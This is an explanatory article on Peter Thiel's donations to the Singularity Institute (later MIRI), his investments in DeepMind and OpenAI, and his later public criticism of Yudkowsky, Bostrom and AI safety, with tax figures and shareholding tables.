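# Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute: from chief donor to critic of AI safety

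## What was the Singularity Institute, and what did Peter Thiel give it?

Peter Thiel is an American technology investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal, the data-analysis company Palantir and the venture capital firm Founders Fund, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. From the winter of 2005 he gave money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a tiny nonprofit whose staff expected machines to outthink people one day and wanted to make sure this went well. The institute, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013, was an early centre of AI safety, the research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Thiel was its best-known backer for roughly a decade. Since 2022 he has said publicly that the institute turned against technology, and in lectures in 2025 he named its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky,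 as an example of the danger he sees in people who want to stop AI.

### The institute before Thiel

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They meant to build a thinking machine themselves. The "singularity" in the name referred to a supposed point at which machines smarter than people begin to improve technology, and themselves, ever faster. The idea is that a system good enough at programming to improve its own code would become a better programmer, which would let it find improvements it had missed before, and so on. A system that can do the full range of human intellectual work is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. If an AGI kept improving itself in this way, it could become a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human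 at nearly all intellectual tasks.

The institute called the program that starts the loop "seed AI". In the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky announced that the institute had won charitable status and could take tax-deductible gifts. In that notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he described its work as the analysis of seed AI, of the singularity, and of "Friendly AI (goal architectures for benevolence)". That summer the institute launched Flare, its own programming language for this work, but it cancelled the project in 2003.

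Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence whose goals are good for people. It came to dominate the institute's work because he concluded, some time between 2000 and 2003, that a mind smart enough to remake the world would not necessarily see what is right and act on it. He had originally assumed that it would. Making a chess program stronger makes it better at winning but doesn't give it a second aim. By the same logic, a superintelligence would be very good at reaching whatever goal its makers had given it, even a badly specified one, so somebody has to work out the goal first. Researchers now call this problem alignment.

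Very few people were funding the institute's work. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, reports a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the technology industry's wealth was concentrated.

### The gifts, from 2005 to 2014

Thiel and Yudkowsky met later that year at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology and other far-off technologies. Within months, Thiel promised to match donations that others made to the Singularity Institute between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, up to $100,000. According to Timelines, the other donors reached the limit, so the institute raised about $200,000 in two months, half of it from Thiel. The money transformed the institute, but it was a fairly small sum for Thiel. In 2006 he also pledged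 a $3.5 million matching grant to the Methuselah Foundation for research against ageing, according to the introduction to *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview with him in the magazine Reason.

On 13 February 2006, six days before the challenge closed, Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors. Members of such boards usually lend a charity their names and advice, while its directors make the decisions. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a compilation of the institute's tax filings by the American newsroom ProPublica, does not list Thiel as a director or officer for any year from 2014 on.

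The institute next set up the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books had popularized the idea of the singularity. It held the first summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and ran one every year until 2012, alternating in the later years between New York and the Bay Area. Thiel stayed involved as a speaker and a guest. Reason's interviewer spoke with him between sessions at one summit, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind reached him through the August 2010 summit.

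Admission was free until 2008, so the early summits needed donors. The 2007 summit in San Francisco cost $101,577. By 2010 the conference was making a surplus, which the reviewer in *SIAI* had not expected. In 2012 the institute's programme income, essentially summit money, was $295,086, or 18% of its revenue. That December, Singularity University, a separate company that taught executives about new technology, announced that it had bought the summit. The institute's 2012 return shows $332,324 from sales of assets, which may include the price of the summit, but the summary figures do not itemise the sales.

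The result of the second matching challenge, in 2007, is less certain. Its goal was $400,000, and Thiel was to supply half. Supporters recalled the result differently a few years later. One said the challenge was still below halfway at the deadline, and another remembered about $270,000. The institute's filings don't give a total for the challenge, but the reviewer found three large gifts in them for 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. If all of Thiel's gift was matching money, the challenge raised about $250,000, close to the higher recollection. But Zahra and Cartmell gave $198,000 between them, and if their gifts had counted towards the challenge, Thiel would have owed almost his full $200,000. Either those two gifts fell outside it, or Zahra and Cartmell were providing matching money themselves, or Thiel paid part of his share in another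 year. Most likely the challenge got past halfway but fell well short of its goal.

In December 2010 Thiel invited other rich people to an auditorium in San Francisco, where eight organisations, including the Singularity Institute, had about five minutes each to present themselves. Wade Roush, who described the event in Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, counted about 200 guests. Other groups wanted to reverse ageing or found independent cities on the ocean. Thiel granted that all this might sound "really weird and really strange", but argued that anything truly new will look weird at first. His foundation offered to match every gift made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organisation per guest. If every guest had given the full amount to every group, the foundation would have owed about $1.6 million, including about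 $200,000 to the institute. The actual sum was probably a good deal lower. The institute received $756,002 in contributions from all donors in 2010.

That same month, other donors began to take over the matching of donations. On 21 December 2010, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, opened their own $125,000 matching challenge for the institute.

The best-documented gift came late. The Thiel Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2015), its tax return for 2014, lists a grant of $250,000 to MIRI. It was the ninth-largest of the listed grants, which totalled almost $8 million and included $600,000 for the anti-ageing SENS Foundation and $400,000 for Leverage Research. The return also lists $29,167 for Vitalik Buterin, a young Canadian on one of Thiel's fellowships for people who skip college. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has since given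 MIRI more than three times as much as Thiel's foundation did.

According to Timelines, the funding continued until 2015. Nothing contradicts that, but the 2014 grant is the last with a known amount and a tax return to support it. MIRI now lists the foundation as a past contributor, meaning that it has given less than $500 in the past five years. That rules out any larger gift since the spring of 2021 but doesn't show whether the foundation gave between 2015 and then. Lack of money was not why the gifts stopped. The foundation spent $9.4 million on its charitable purposes in 2015 and $9.7 million in 2016, according to ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*.

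### Why a charity with one big donor needs small gifts

Matching challenges suit a charity like the institute for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. In the United States a charity that lives on donations keeps its status as a public charity by passing a public support test. Over a five-year period, at least a third of its support has to come from the public, and in this sum one donor's gifts count only up to 2% of the charity's total support. (Gifts from government bodies and from other publicly supported charities escape the cap. A private foundation such as Thiel's does not.)

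Suppose a hypothetical charity received $1,000,000 over the five years, with $600,000 from one donor and $400,000 in small gifts of no more than $20,000 each. The large donation counts only up to 2% of the total, or $20,000, while the small gifts count in full. Public support is therefore $420,000, or 42%, and the charity passes. If the large donor had given $800,000 and the small donors $200,000, the total would be the same, but public support would fall to $220,000, or 22%. The charity would then need about $165,000 more in small gifts to reach one-third.

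A charity that gets less than a third of its support from the public can still pass with as little as 10% if it persuades the tax authorities that it is not controlled by a few donors. It can do this with other evidence, such as a continuous effort to raise money from the public. If it fails that test too, it becomes a private foundation, which faces stricter rules and whose donors get less generous tax deductions.

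A dollar-for-dollar match avoids the problem. If one donor matches small gifts exactly, the small gifts are half of the money and count in full, while the match counts as only 2% of the total, so public support comes to 52% however large the match. In a fundraising appeal around 2011, the institute warned its supporters that it was running short of public support. There is no evidence that Thiel had the rule in mind in 2005, and donors like matches anyway because they draw in other people's money.

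### Was Thiel the chief donor?

MIRI's *Top Contributors* list of 30 April 2026 credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. Thiel has no separate entry, so the figure presumably includes his personal gifts from the early years. After subtracting the $100,000 from the first challenge, the $125,000 from 2007 and the $250,000 from 2014, about $1.15 million remains undated. Most of it must have come between 2008 and 2013 or in 2015.

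The institute's income gives the sum some scale. These are its figures for the last six years in which Thiel was supposedly a donor, from ProPublica:

| Year | Contributions from all donors | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,659,357 |

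(Revenue in 2014 is lower than contributions because the institute booked a loss on assets it sold.)

Contributions over the six years add up to about $6.6 million. Thiel's $1,627,000 equals about a quarter of that, but some of it arrived outside this period, so his share was smaller. In 2014, the only year with firm figures for both his foundation's giving and total contributions, the foundation supplied 20%. His share was probably larger at the start. He put up half of the first challenge, and in 2007 he gave 39% of the money in the three large gifts, though Zahra gave only $2,000 less.

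Thiel was the institute's "chief donor" in the sense that he was its largest single donor, at least until about 2010, but he did not provide most of its funding. After 2010 Tallinn became a donor on a similar scale. MIRI credits him with $1,631,447 in all, which is within $5,000 of Thiel's total. No other donor on MIRI's list who is likely to have given much before 2016 comes close. The list leaves out people who did not want a mention, and Zahra is missing from it. But in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, which lists its largest contributors, including anonymous ones, all the anonymous gifts date from 2017 or later.

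A fifth or a quarter of the budget was still a lot to get from one person. The reviewer in *SIAI* had expected the institute to rely on small gifts from enthusiasts, but found that Thiel and a few other large donors supplied most of its revenue. The institute had less than a year of reserves at the time, so if Thiel had stopped giving in 2008 or 2009, it would probably have had to cut staff or programmes.

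The gifts look much smaller when compared with the spending of Thiel's foundation, which put about $43 million toward its charitable purposes from 2009 to 2014. Even if the institute had received its whole $1,627,000 in those six years, that would have been less than 4% of the foundation's charitable spending.

Thiel's total is also small beside what came later. MIRI credits $5,411,216 to Buterin and $15,925,143, nearly ten times Thiel's total, to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that took up AI risk in the 2010s. Open Philanthropy said it was making one grant of $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". But the totals don't reflect that Thiel gave when the institute had little other money. An early $100,000 very likely did more for its survival than a later million.

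### What the money paid for

SMU, a university in Dallas, credits Thiel in a speaker biography with funding "the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute". That description overstates how much of its money the institute spent on AI research in those years.

Up to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research. In 2006, the year of Thiel's first gift, it moved its key people onto salaries, and their combined pay jumped. Their pay then fell over the next few years while donations kept growing, and more of the budget went to the summits, a summer intern scheme from 2008, and a visiting fellows programme from 2009. In 2008 the institute gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build AGI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website about clear thinking that became the institute's main recruiting ground. Donations in 2009 were funding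 a conference and a community at least as much as research on Friendly AI.

In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803 from the institute, nearly as much as Thiel had given it in 2007.

In 2013, after the sale of the summit, the newly renamed MIRI announced that it would cut back on public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The $250,000 grant in 2014 therefore went to a rather different organisation from the one Thiel had first supported. It was now a small research group that spent a little under half of its $947,787 budget on pay. It is unclear whether he gave the money for the mathematics. The foundation listed it on its tax return as a "Thiel Foundation General Grant", the same words it used for its gifts to the Ayn Rand Institute and to a Christian house of studies in San Francisco. The 2006 and 2007 gifts have no recorded purpose beyond the challenges themselves,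 so it is impossible to trace a particular paper, salary or summit to Thiel's money.

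## Which AI companies did Thiel back, and what part did the institute play?

Thiel put more money into companies trying to build AGI than into the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), a charity concerned with AGI's risks. In 2010 he and Founders Fund agreed to invest about $2.25 million in DeepMind, a London start-up. That is more than all the gifts MIRI credits to his foundation. Yudkowsky made the introduction. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk's anger at the sale was one of his reasons for helping to start OpenAI the next year, and Thiel was among its announced backers.

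### How DeepMind reached Thiel

The connection began with Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand. In 2000 he heard a talk by Yudkowsky that made him take superintelligence seriously. By 2010 he was planning a company with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy who had designed computer games, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had set up a helpline for young Muslims.

Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about 17. Hassabis therefore didn't need Yudkowsky to interest him in AI, but he lacked money. Investors like to see a product, and in 2010 AI could not even recognise a photo of a cat.

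Thiel looked like the best hope, and the institute's Singularity Summit was a good place to find him, since he had helped set it up. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the August 2010 summit to reach him. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI race, quotes Hassabis as saying he had spent a year preparing for the meeting. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's book, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel.

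Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about chess instead of the company. He said the game was all about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Players value each at about three pawns, but the pieces move differently, so which one is better depends on the position. Thiel was interested enough to invite him to his house the next day to pitch the company.

Mallaby gave this account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, saying the first conversation took place at the conference. Metz and colleagues place it at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, with a chessboard in the living room. If the party was part of the summit weekend, as seems likely, both versions are roughly right. Both rely on Hassabis's memory, though Mallaby also spoke to Thiel.

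Metz and colleagues put the investment at £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. Mallaby gives a round $2 million for half the company, at a valuation of $4 million. He called that "a derisively small amount", but Hassabis had no other investor.

Luke Nosek, a partner who had worked with Thiel at PayPal and championed the firm's investment in Musk's SpaceX, pushed the deal through Founders Fund. According to Mallaby, Hassabis won Nosek over at once, while Thiel was interested but more reserved. The main obstacle was the company's location in London. Thiel wanted it to move to Silicon Valley, and Hassabis had to talk him out of it. Nosek told his partners that he would fly to London for the board meetings. Nosek's support carried more weight because Thiel had set up Founders Fund to avoid collective decisions. Thiel thought that voting would produce a portfolio of start-ups that nobody objected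 to.

### What the stake came to

The firm grew less keen as the sums got bigger. Other partners asked what the product would be, and Hassabis thought the question showed that they hadn't understood AGI, which would change every product. Nosek told him that Founders Fund would lead the third funding round, but at the last minute it declined to lead, though it still put some money in. By late 2012 Thiel had given up on investing further because DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a second review of Mallaby's book. Metz and colleagues report that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of that year, so "too mainstream" makes more sense for an investor who only wanted ideas that others had missed, though the reviewer finds it bizarre for 2012.

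By then Hassabis was spending about half his time looking for money in California, and he hated it. He sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* takes the shareholdings at the sale from the company's annual return. The percentages and values below are calculated from the article's share counts and its sale price of $600 million, assuming every share was paid the same amount.

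| Holder | Shares | Stake | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk, through a trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
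| All others | 6,358,011 | 38.8% | $233 million |

The fund owned more shares than any one cofounder but fewer than the three combined, who had 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7%. Pulse's article opens with the claim that the fund owned more than "all three", which is true only if they are counted separately. The price is uncertain. Fortune (2023) gives $500 million, Metz and colleagues $650 million, and Mallaby £400 million, or $658 million. At those prices, the fund's stake was worth between $137 million and $180 million.

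Dividing any of these figures by $2.25 million would not give Thiel's return, because Founders Fund bought some of its shares in later rounds, at prices that can't be worked out from the share counts. DeepMind also kept issuing new shares, which shrank the stake of anyone who didn't buy more. According to filings at Companies House, the British company register, its share capital had a face value of £906.43 after an issue in December 2011 and £1,044.12 after another in early 2012. An investor who held half the company before the second issue and bought nothing in it would have held about 43% afterwards.

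Nosek represented Founders Fund on DeepMind's board. A DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that the founders always had a majority on the board. The filing list in Companies House's *DeepMind Technologies Limited* shows that Nosek, Bart Swanson and Jaan Tallinn all left the board at the time of the sale. That would mean three outsiders and three founders, so the founders' majority presumably came from the company's voting rules.

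Tallinn, the Skype developer, also invested in DeepMind through his fund, which joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. So the institute's two largest early donors both had money in DeepMind, and together they accounted for two of DeepMind's directors.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Musk also came to DeepMind through Thiel's circle. About two years after the first investment, he met Hassabis at a Founders Fund conference. Hassabis arranged to tour SpaceX, and the two had lunch there. Musk said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people to Mars. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of this and was speechless. He bought a stake in DeepMind soon afterwards.

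He then bragged about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which is how Google noticed DeepMind, according to millicosm. When Google moved to buy the company, Musk tried to stop it. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he told Hassabis, according to the biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in Fortune. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk didn't have the computers. Facebook offered the founders more than Google did but would not accept their two conditions, that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI.

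That board first met on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX, with Musk as a member. About a month earlier, he and Page had quarrelled at a party over whether machines would destroy humanity. Isaacson dates a similar quarrel to 2013. Musk had also been meeting Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI as a rival to Google. Hassabis was furious. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, had listened to DeepMind's plans in the meeting and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

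Thiel knew Altman well by then. He had supplied much of the money for Altman's investment fund, Hydrazine Capital, in 2012, and he became a part-time partner at Y Combinator in 2015. But Metz and colleagues, who drew on more than 80 interviews, describe no role for him in planning OpenAI.

OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015 lists Thiel as one of nine donors who had together committed $1 billion. The others included Musk, Altman, Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI said then that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years, and most of the $1 billion never arrived as donations. In 2024, OpenAI said that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. It gave no figure for Thiel in either statement. If he gave through his foundation, the sum must have been a small part of the $1 billion,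 because the foundation's total charitable spending was less than $10 million a year at the time. He may instead have given privately or given nothing.

Whatever Thiel gave OpenAI in 2015 was a donation to a nonprofit, so he received no shares for it. Founders Fund bought a stake in a 2023 share sale that valued OpenAI at somewhat under $30 billion.

The firm had also been an early investor in Vicarious, a Californian company founded in 2010 to build AGI using ideas about how the brain works. Vicarious ended up working on robots, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022. In February 2026 Founders Fund co-led a $30 billion financing of Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started in 2021. Amodei had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety.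 By 2026 Thiel had been attacking that camp in public for several years, so his firm's investments don't reliably reflect his opinions.

### Did the institute help start the race to AGI?

In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey credits the relationship between Thiel and Yudkowsky with launching the AI boom. *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, in the Washington Free Beacon, points out that her book brings Yudkowsky in at the start. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

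The DeepMind part of this is well documented. In two separate accounts, Yudkowsky made the introduction, and the company's filings confirm the size of Founders Fund's stake. The evidence for Yudkowsky's role in the decision to start OpenAI is mainly Altman's word. Altman was in a position to know, but he was also needling Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI should not exist.

Mallaby thinks DeepMind would not have found the money without Thiel, because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. That seems right for 2010. Hassabis probably didn't need the introduction, since he had been planning his approach for a year and was on the summit's programme, but without the summit he would have had a much harder time getting near Thiel.

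In the autumn of 2012 Hinton, then a professor in Toronto, and two students published a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. The three then put themselves up for auction. DeepMind dropped out early and Microsoft later, and Google won at $44 million while Baidu, the Chinese internet company, was still bidding. Neither Thiel nor the institute had anything to do with the network, which did more to start the boom in AI than anything DeepMind had done by then. If Thiel had said no in 2010, Hassabis and Legg could probably have raised money by 2013, or taken well-paid jobs at Google. If so, Thiel's money gave DeepMind a head start of two or three years.

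Hagey's claim holds up better for the rivalry between the labs than for the technology. Musk seems to have got his fear of superintelligence from Hassabis, whom he met through Founders Fund, and OpenAI was his response to Google's ownership of DeepMind. Without the investment in DeepMind, it is hard to see OpenAI starting in 2015 in the form it did. OpenAI could have managed without Thiel's donation, though, since Musk alone gave tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic needed Founders Fund even less, because it had already taken $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google by the end of 2023.

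The institute's ideas may have mattered as much as its contacts. Yudkowsky had spent a decade telling people that the first superintelligence would decide humanity's future, and some who believed him concluded that they should build it themselves. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that AGI would be safest if a single group built it first. DeepMind's founders believed they were the right group because they understood the danger. Musk and Altman reasoned in much the same way about OpenAI, and Amodei about Anthropic.

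## Why did Thiel turn against the institute and AI safety?

Thiel says he turned against the institute because it changed and he didn't. He gave this explanation in speeches at Stanford in November 2022 and at the Oxford Union, a student debating society, in January 2023. The institute did change, but earlier than he remembers and at first in a different way. His own view of AI seems to have changed too.

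### Thiel's account

The first talk, "The End of the Future", was part of a conference on academic freedom (Stanford, 2022). Like the Oxford speech, it was mostly about Thiel's stagnation thesis, the claim that progress outside computing has slowed greatly since about 1970. Thiel thinks fear is a large part of the reason. At Oxford he said universities had stalled because "science and technology are just too dangerous".

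Thiel's latest example was AI. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post, transcribes his remarks at Oxford. He said that around 2003 people had misgivings about biotech, rockets and nuclear power but still told a hopeful story about AI. He remembered the Singularity Institute as "accelerationist". Its people wanted faster progress, but they knew it would take hard work to ensure that a machine smarter than any human was friendly. By 2015 he had reconnected with many of them, and they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast. He said the group had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", after the annual festival in the Nevada desert, and had gone from transhumanist (wanting to use technology to overcome human limits) to Luddite (wanting to slow or stop technology). He said that a post Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 finally confirmed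 his suspicion.

### The institute's stated purpose

American charities have to state their purpose on their tax returns, so it is possible to check Thiel's memory against what the institute wrote at the time. Timelines gives the wording for each period:

| Years | Purpose on the tax return |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and foster a community of researchers |
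| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", mainly through research, raising awareness and advice |

Thiel was right that the institute originally meant to build AGI. Safety was also part of its aim five years before his first gift, which is consistent with his account. He is less reliable on how quickly the institute wanted to build it. Yudkowsky was in a hurry in 2000, when he published "The Plan to Singularity", but by 2003 he had come to put getting the machine's goals right ahead of speed. The institute's most accelerationist years were over by the time Thiel arrived in 2005.

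The institute also stopped trying to build AGI well before 2015. Ben Goertzel, who became its research director in 2007, led its work on the AGI project OpenCog, with 11 student interns in the summer of 2008. The institute then lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010, the same year the institute added the word "theory" to its stated purpose. The 2013 statement of purpose still allowed MIRI to build a superintelligence itself "as necessary", but by then MIRI was mainly doing mathematics. Thiel's foundation still supported it in 2014.

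His date of 2015 matches when his funding apparently ended. He had to reconnect with people, which suggests he had lost touch, and a gradual change can look sudden to someone who has been away. In December 2015 he joined the backers of OpenAI, which promised to build AGI for everyone's benefit. That is close to what he remembered liking about the institute.

Thiel's word "Luddite" was wrong for the MIRI he says he found in 2015 and fits the MIRI of 2024 much better, though he may have picked up on real pessimism. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director the next year, saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. But Soares and his colleagues responded with more research, including a new push in 2017, which he wrote in December 2020 had largely failed. MIRI turned to stopping AI later still. In its April 2024 newsletter,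 MIRI (2024) made public communication and policy its top priority, because it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to "hit the brakes" on the most advanced AI.

### How Thiel's own view changed

In 2014 Thiel did not think AGI was close. In *Zero to One*, his book on start-ups, he argued that computers complement people and that being replaced by them was "a worry for the 22nd century". He was still on good terms with people who feared it would come sooner. He had spoken at the first effective altruism summit in 2013, according to the introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a partial transcript of a later interview.

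Thiel disliked stagnation before he broke with the institute, and made it the theme of his 2015 essay "Against Edenism". In *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, the blogger Danforth describes the speech as partly a rehash of that essay. AI safety probably came to conflict with this concern only later. While AGI seemed a century away, a small group thinking about its goals didn't slow progress. By 2022, AI was one of the few fields still moving quickly, and people who wanted to slow it down threatened the main exception to his stagnation thesis.

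Thiel did not become an enthusiast for AI, however. Answering questions after the Oxford speech, he linked AI with surveillance and China and called it communist. He also accepts that technology can be catastrophically dangerous. In *Videos from the Stanford academic freedom conference*, the economist Tyler Cowen described the Stanford talk as Thiel's "concessions to Greta" (the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg). In an interview for the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (2024), Thiel argued that people should take the apocalyptic potential of nuclear weapons and AI seriously.

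Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doubts that Thiel knows the field he criticised. In *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023), his reply to the Oxford speech, Belfield recalls that Thiel spoke at some conferences and donated some money about a decade earlier. As far as Belfield knows, Thiel had not engaged with the field since Belfield joined it. If so, Thiel was judging the field in 2022 largely from what he could read, and he chose two texts.

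### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published the first, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should therefore aim to die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky measured "dignity" by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Going from a 50% chance to 67% doubles the odds, and going from 0.1% to 0.2% almost exactly doubles them too. The second improvement is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it is worth as much as the first on this scale, so a person who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless still has a reason to work on it.

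At Stanford, Thiel compared the post to handing out Kool-Aid at the Peoples Temple, the cult whose members died in a mass murder-suicide in 1978. The comparison misrepresents the post, in which Yudkowsky asked whether dignity meant accepting death and giving up the fight, and answered "Don't be ridiculous." He also told readers not to lie or do anything extreme out of desperation, since such schemes would not work anyway.

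The post is also poor evidence that he had become a Luddite, since it contains no call for a ban or a slowdown. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He publicly argued for a worldwide halt in 2023, after both of Thiel's speeches.

The post is dated April Fool's Day, and at the end an imaginary reader asks whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to work out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. Yudkowsky's pessimism was sincere, but MIRI had not adopted "death with dignity" as a strategy and had not given up. Its researchers did not all share his near-certainty either. In a survey the year before, five of them gave estimates of the chance of catastrophe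 ranging from 66% to 98%. Thiel was therefore wrong to treat the title as an announcement by the institute, though he was right to take Yudkowsky's despair seriously.

Some people who shared Yudkowsky's worries disliked the post too. Ladish wrote in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he found the framing depressing and thought it would make him less effective. He preferred to look for "outs", a term from card games for cards that could still win a losing hand.

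### Bostrom's urn and the danger of world government

The second text was *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics research there would fail because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and eventually somebody would use it.

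The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

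Thiel read out four things that Bostrom supposedly says the world needs to do: restrict technological development, get rid of the wide range of human motives, and establish both extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. Bostrom does discuss all four in the paper, but as possible ways to stabilise the world if it turns out to be vulnerable. He says that it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and that his argument doesn't settle what governments should do. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the effective altruism forum, quotes a passage in which he writes that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

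Thiel also said it was striking that "none of the solutions involve more technology", according to *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union*. This is wrong about Bostrom, who argues that people should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, according to an outline of his paper, *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*. Belfield gives examples of work on protective technologies, such as Alvea, a start-up trying to make vaccines faster, and Anthropic's work on understanding its own models. He also wants regulation and treaties, which Thiel's summary did capture.

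Thiel's main reply was that the remedy, a totalitarian world government, might be worse than Armageddon, an argument he put partly in biblical terms. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* offers a fuller secular version. It argues that Bostrom has no mechanism to ensure that a global state would remain committed to humanity's survival once it had the power to protect it. A faction could capture the state, and no other government would be left to oppose it. Its rulers would also have a reason to search for black balls themselves, because new weapons would help them stay in power. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and he too warns against relying too much on governance.

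These are good reasons to fear a world government, but they can't settle the matter alone. If lasting tyranny is exactly as bad as devastation, and a world government would reliably prevent devastation, the answer depends on which is more likely. Thiel would be right if AI had a 10% chance of devastating an ungoverned world and a world government had a 30% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, but wrong if the two numbers were reversed. He gave neither number, so he had not shown that a world government would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

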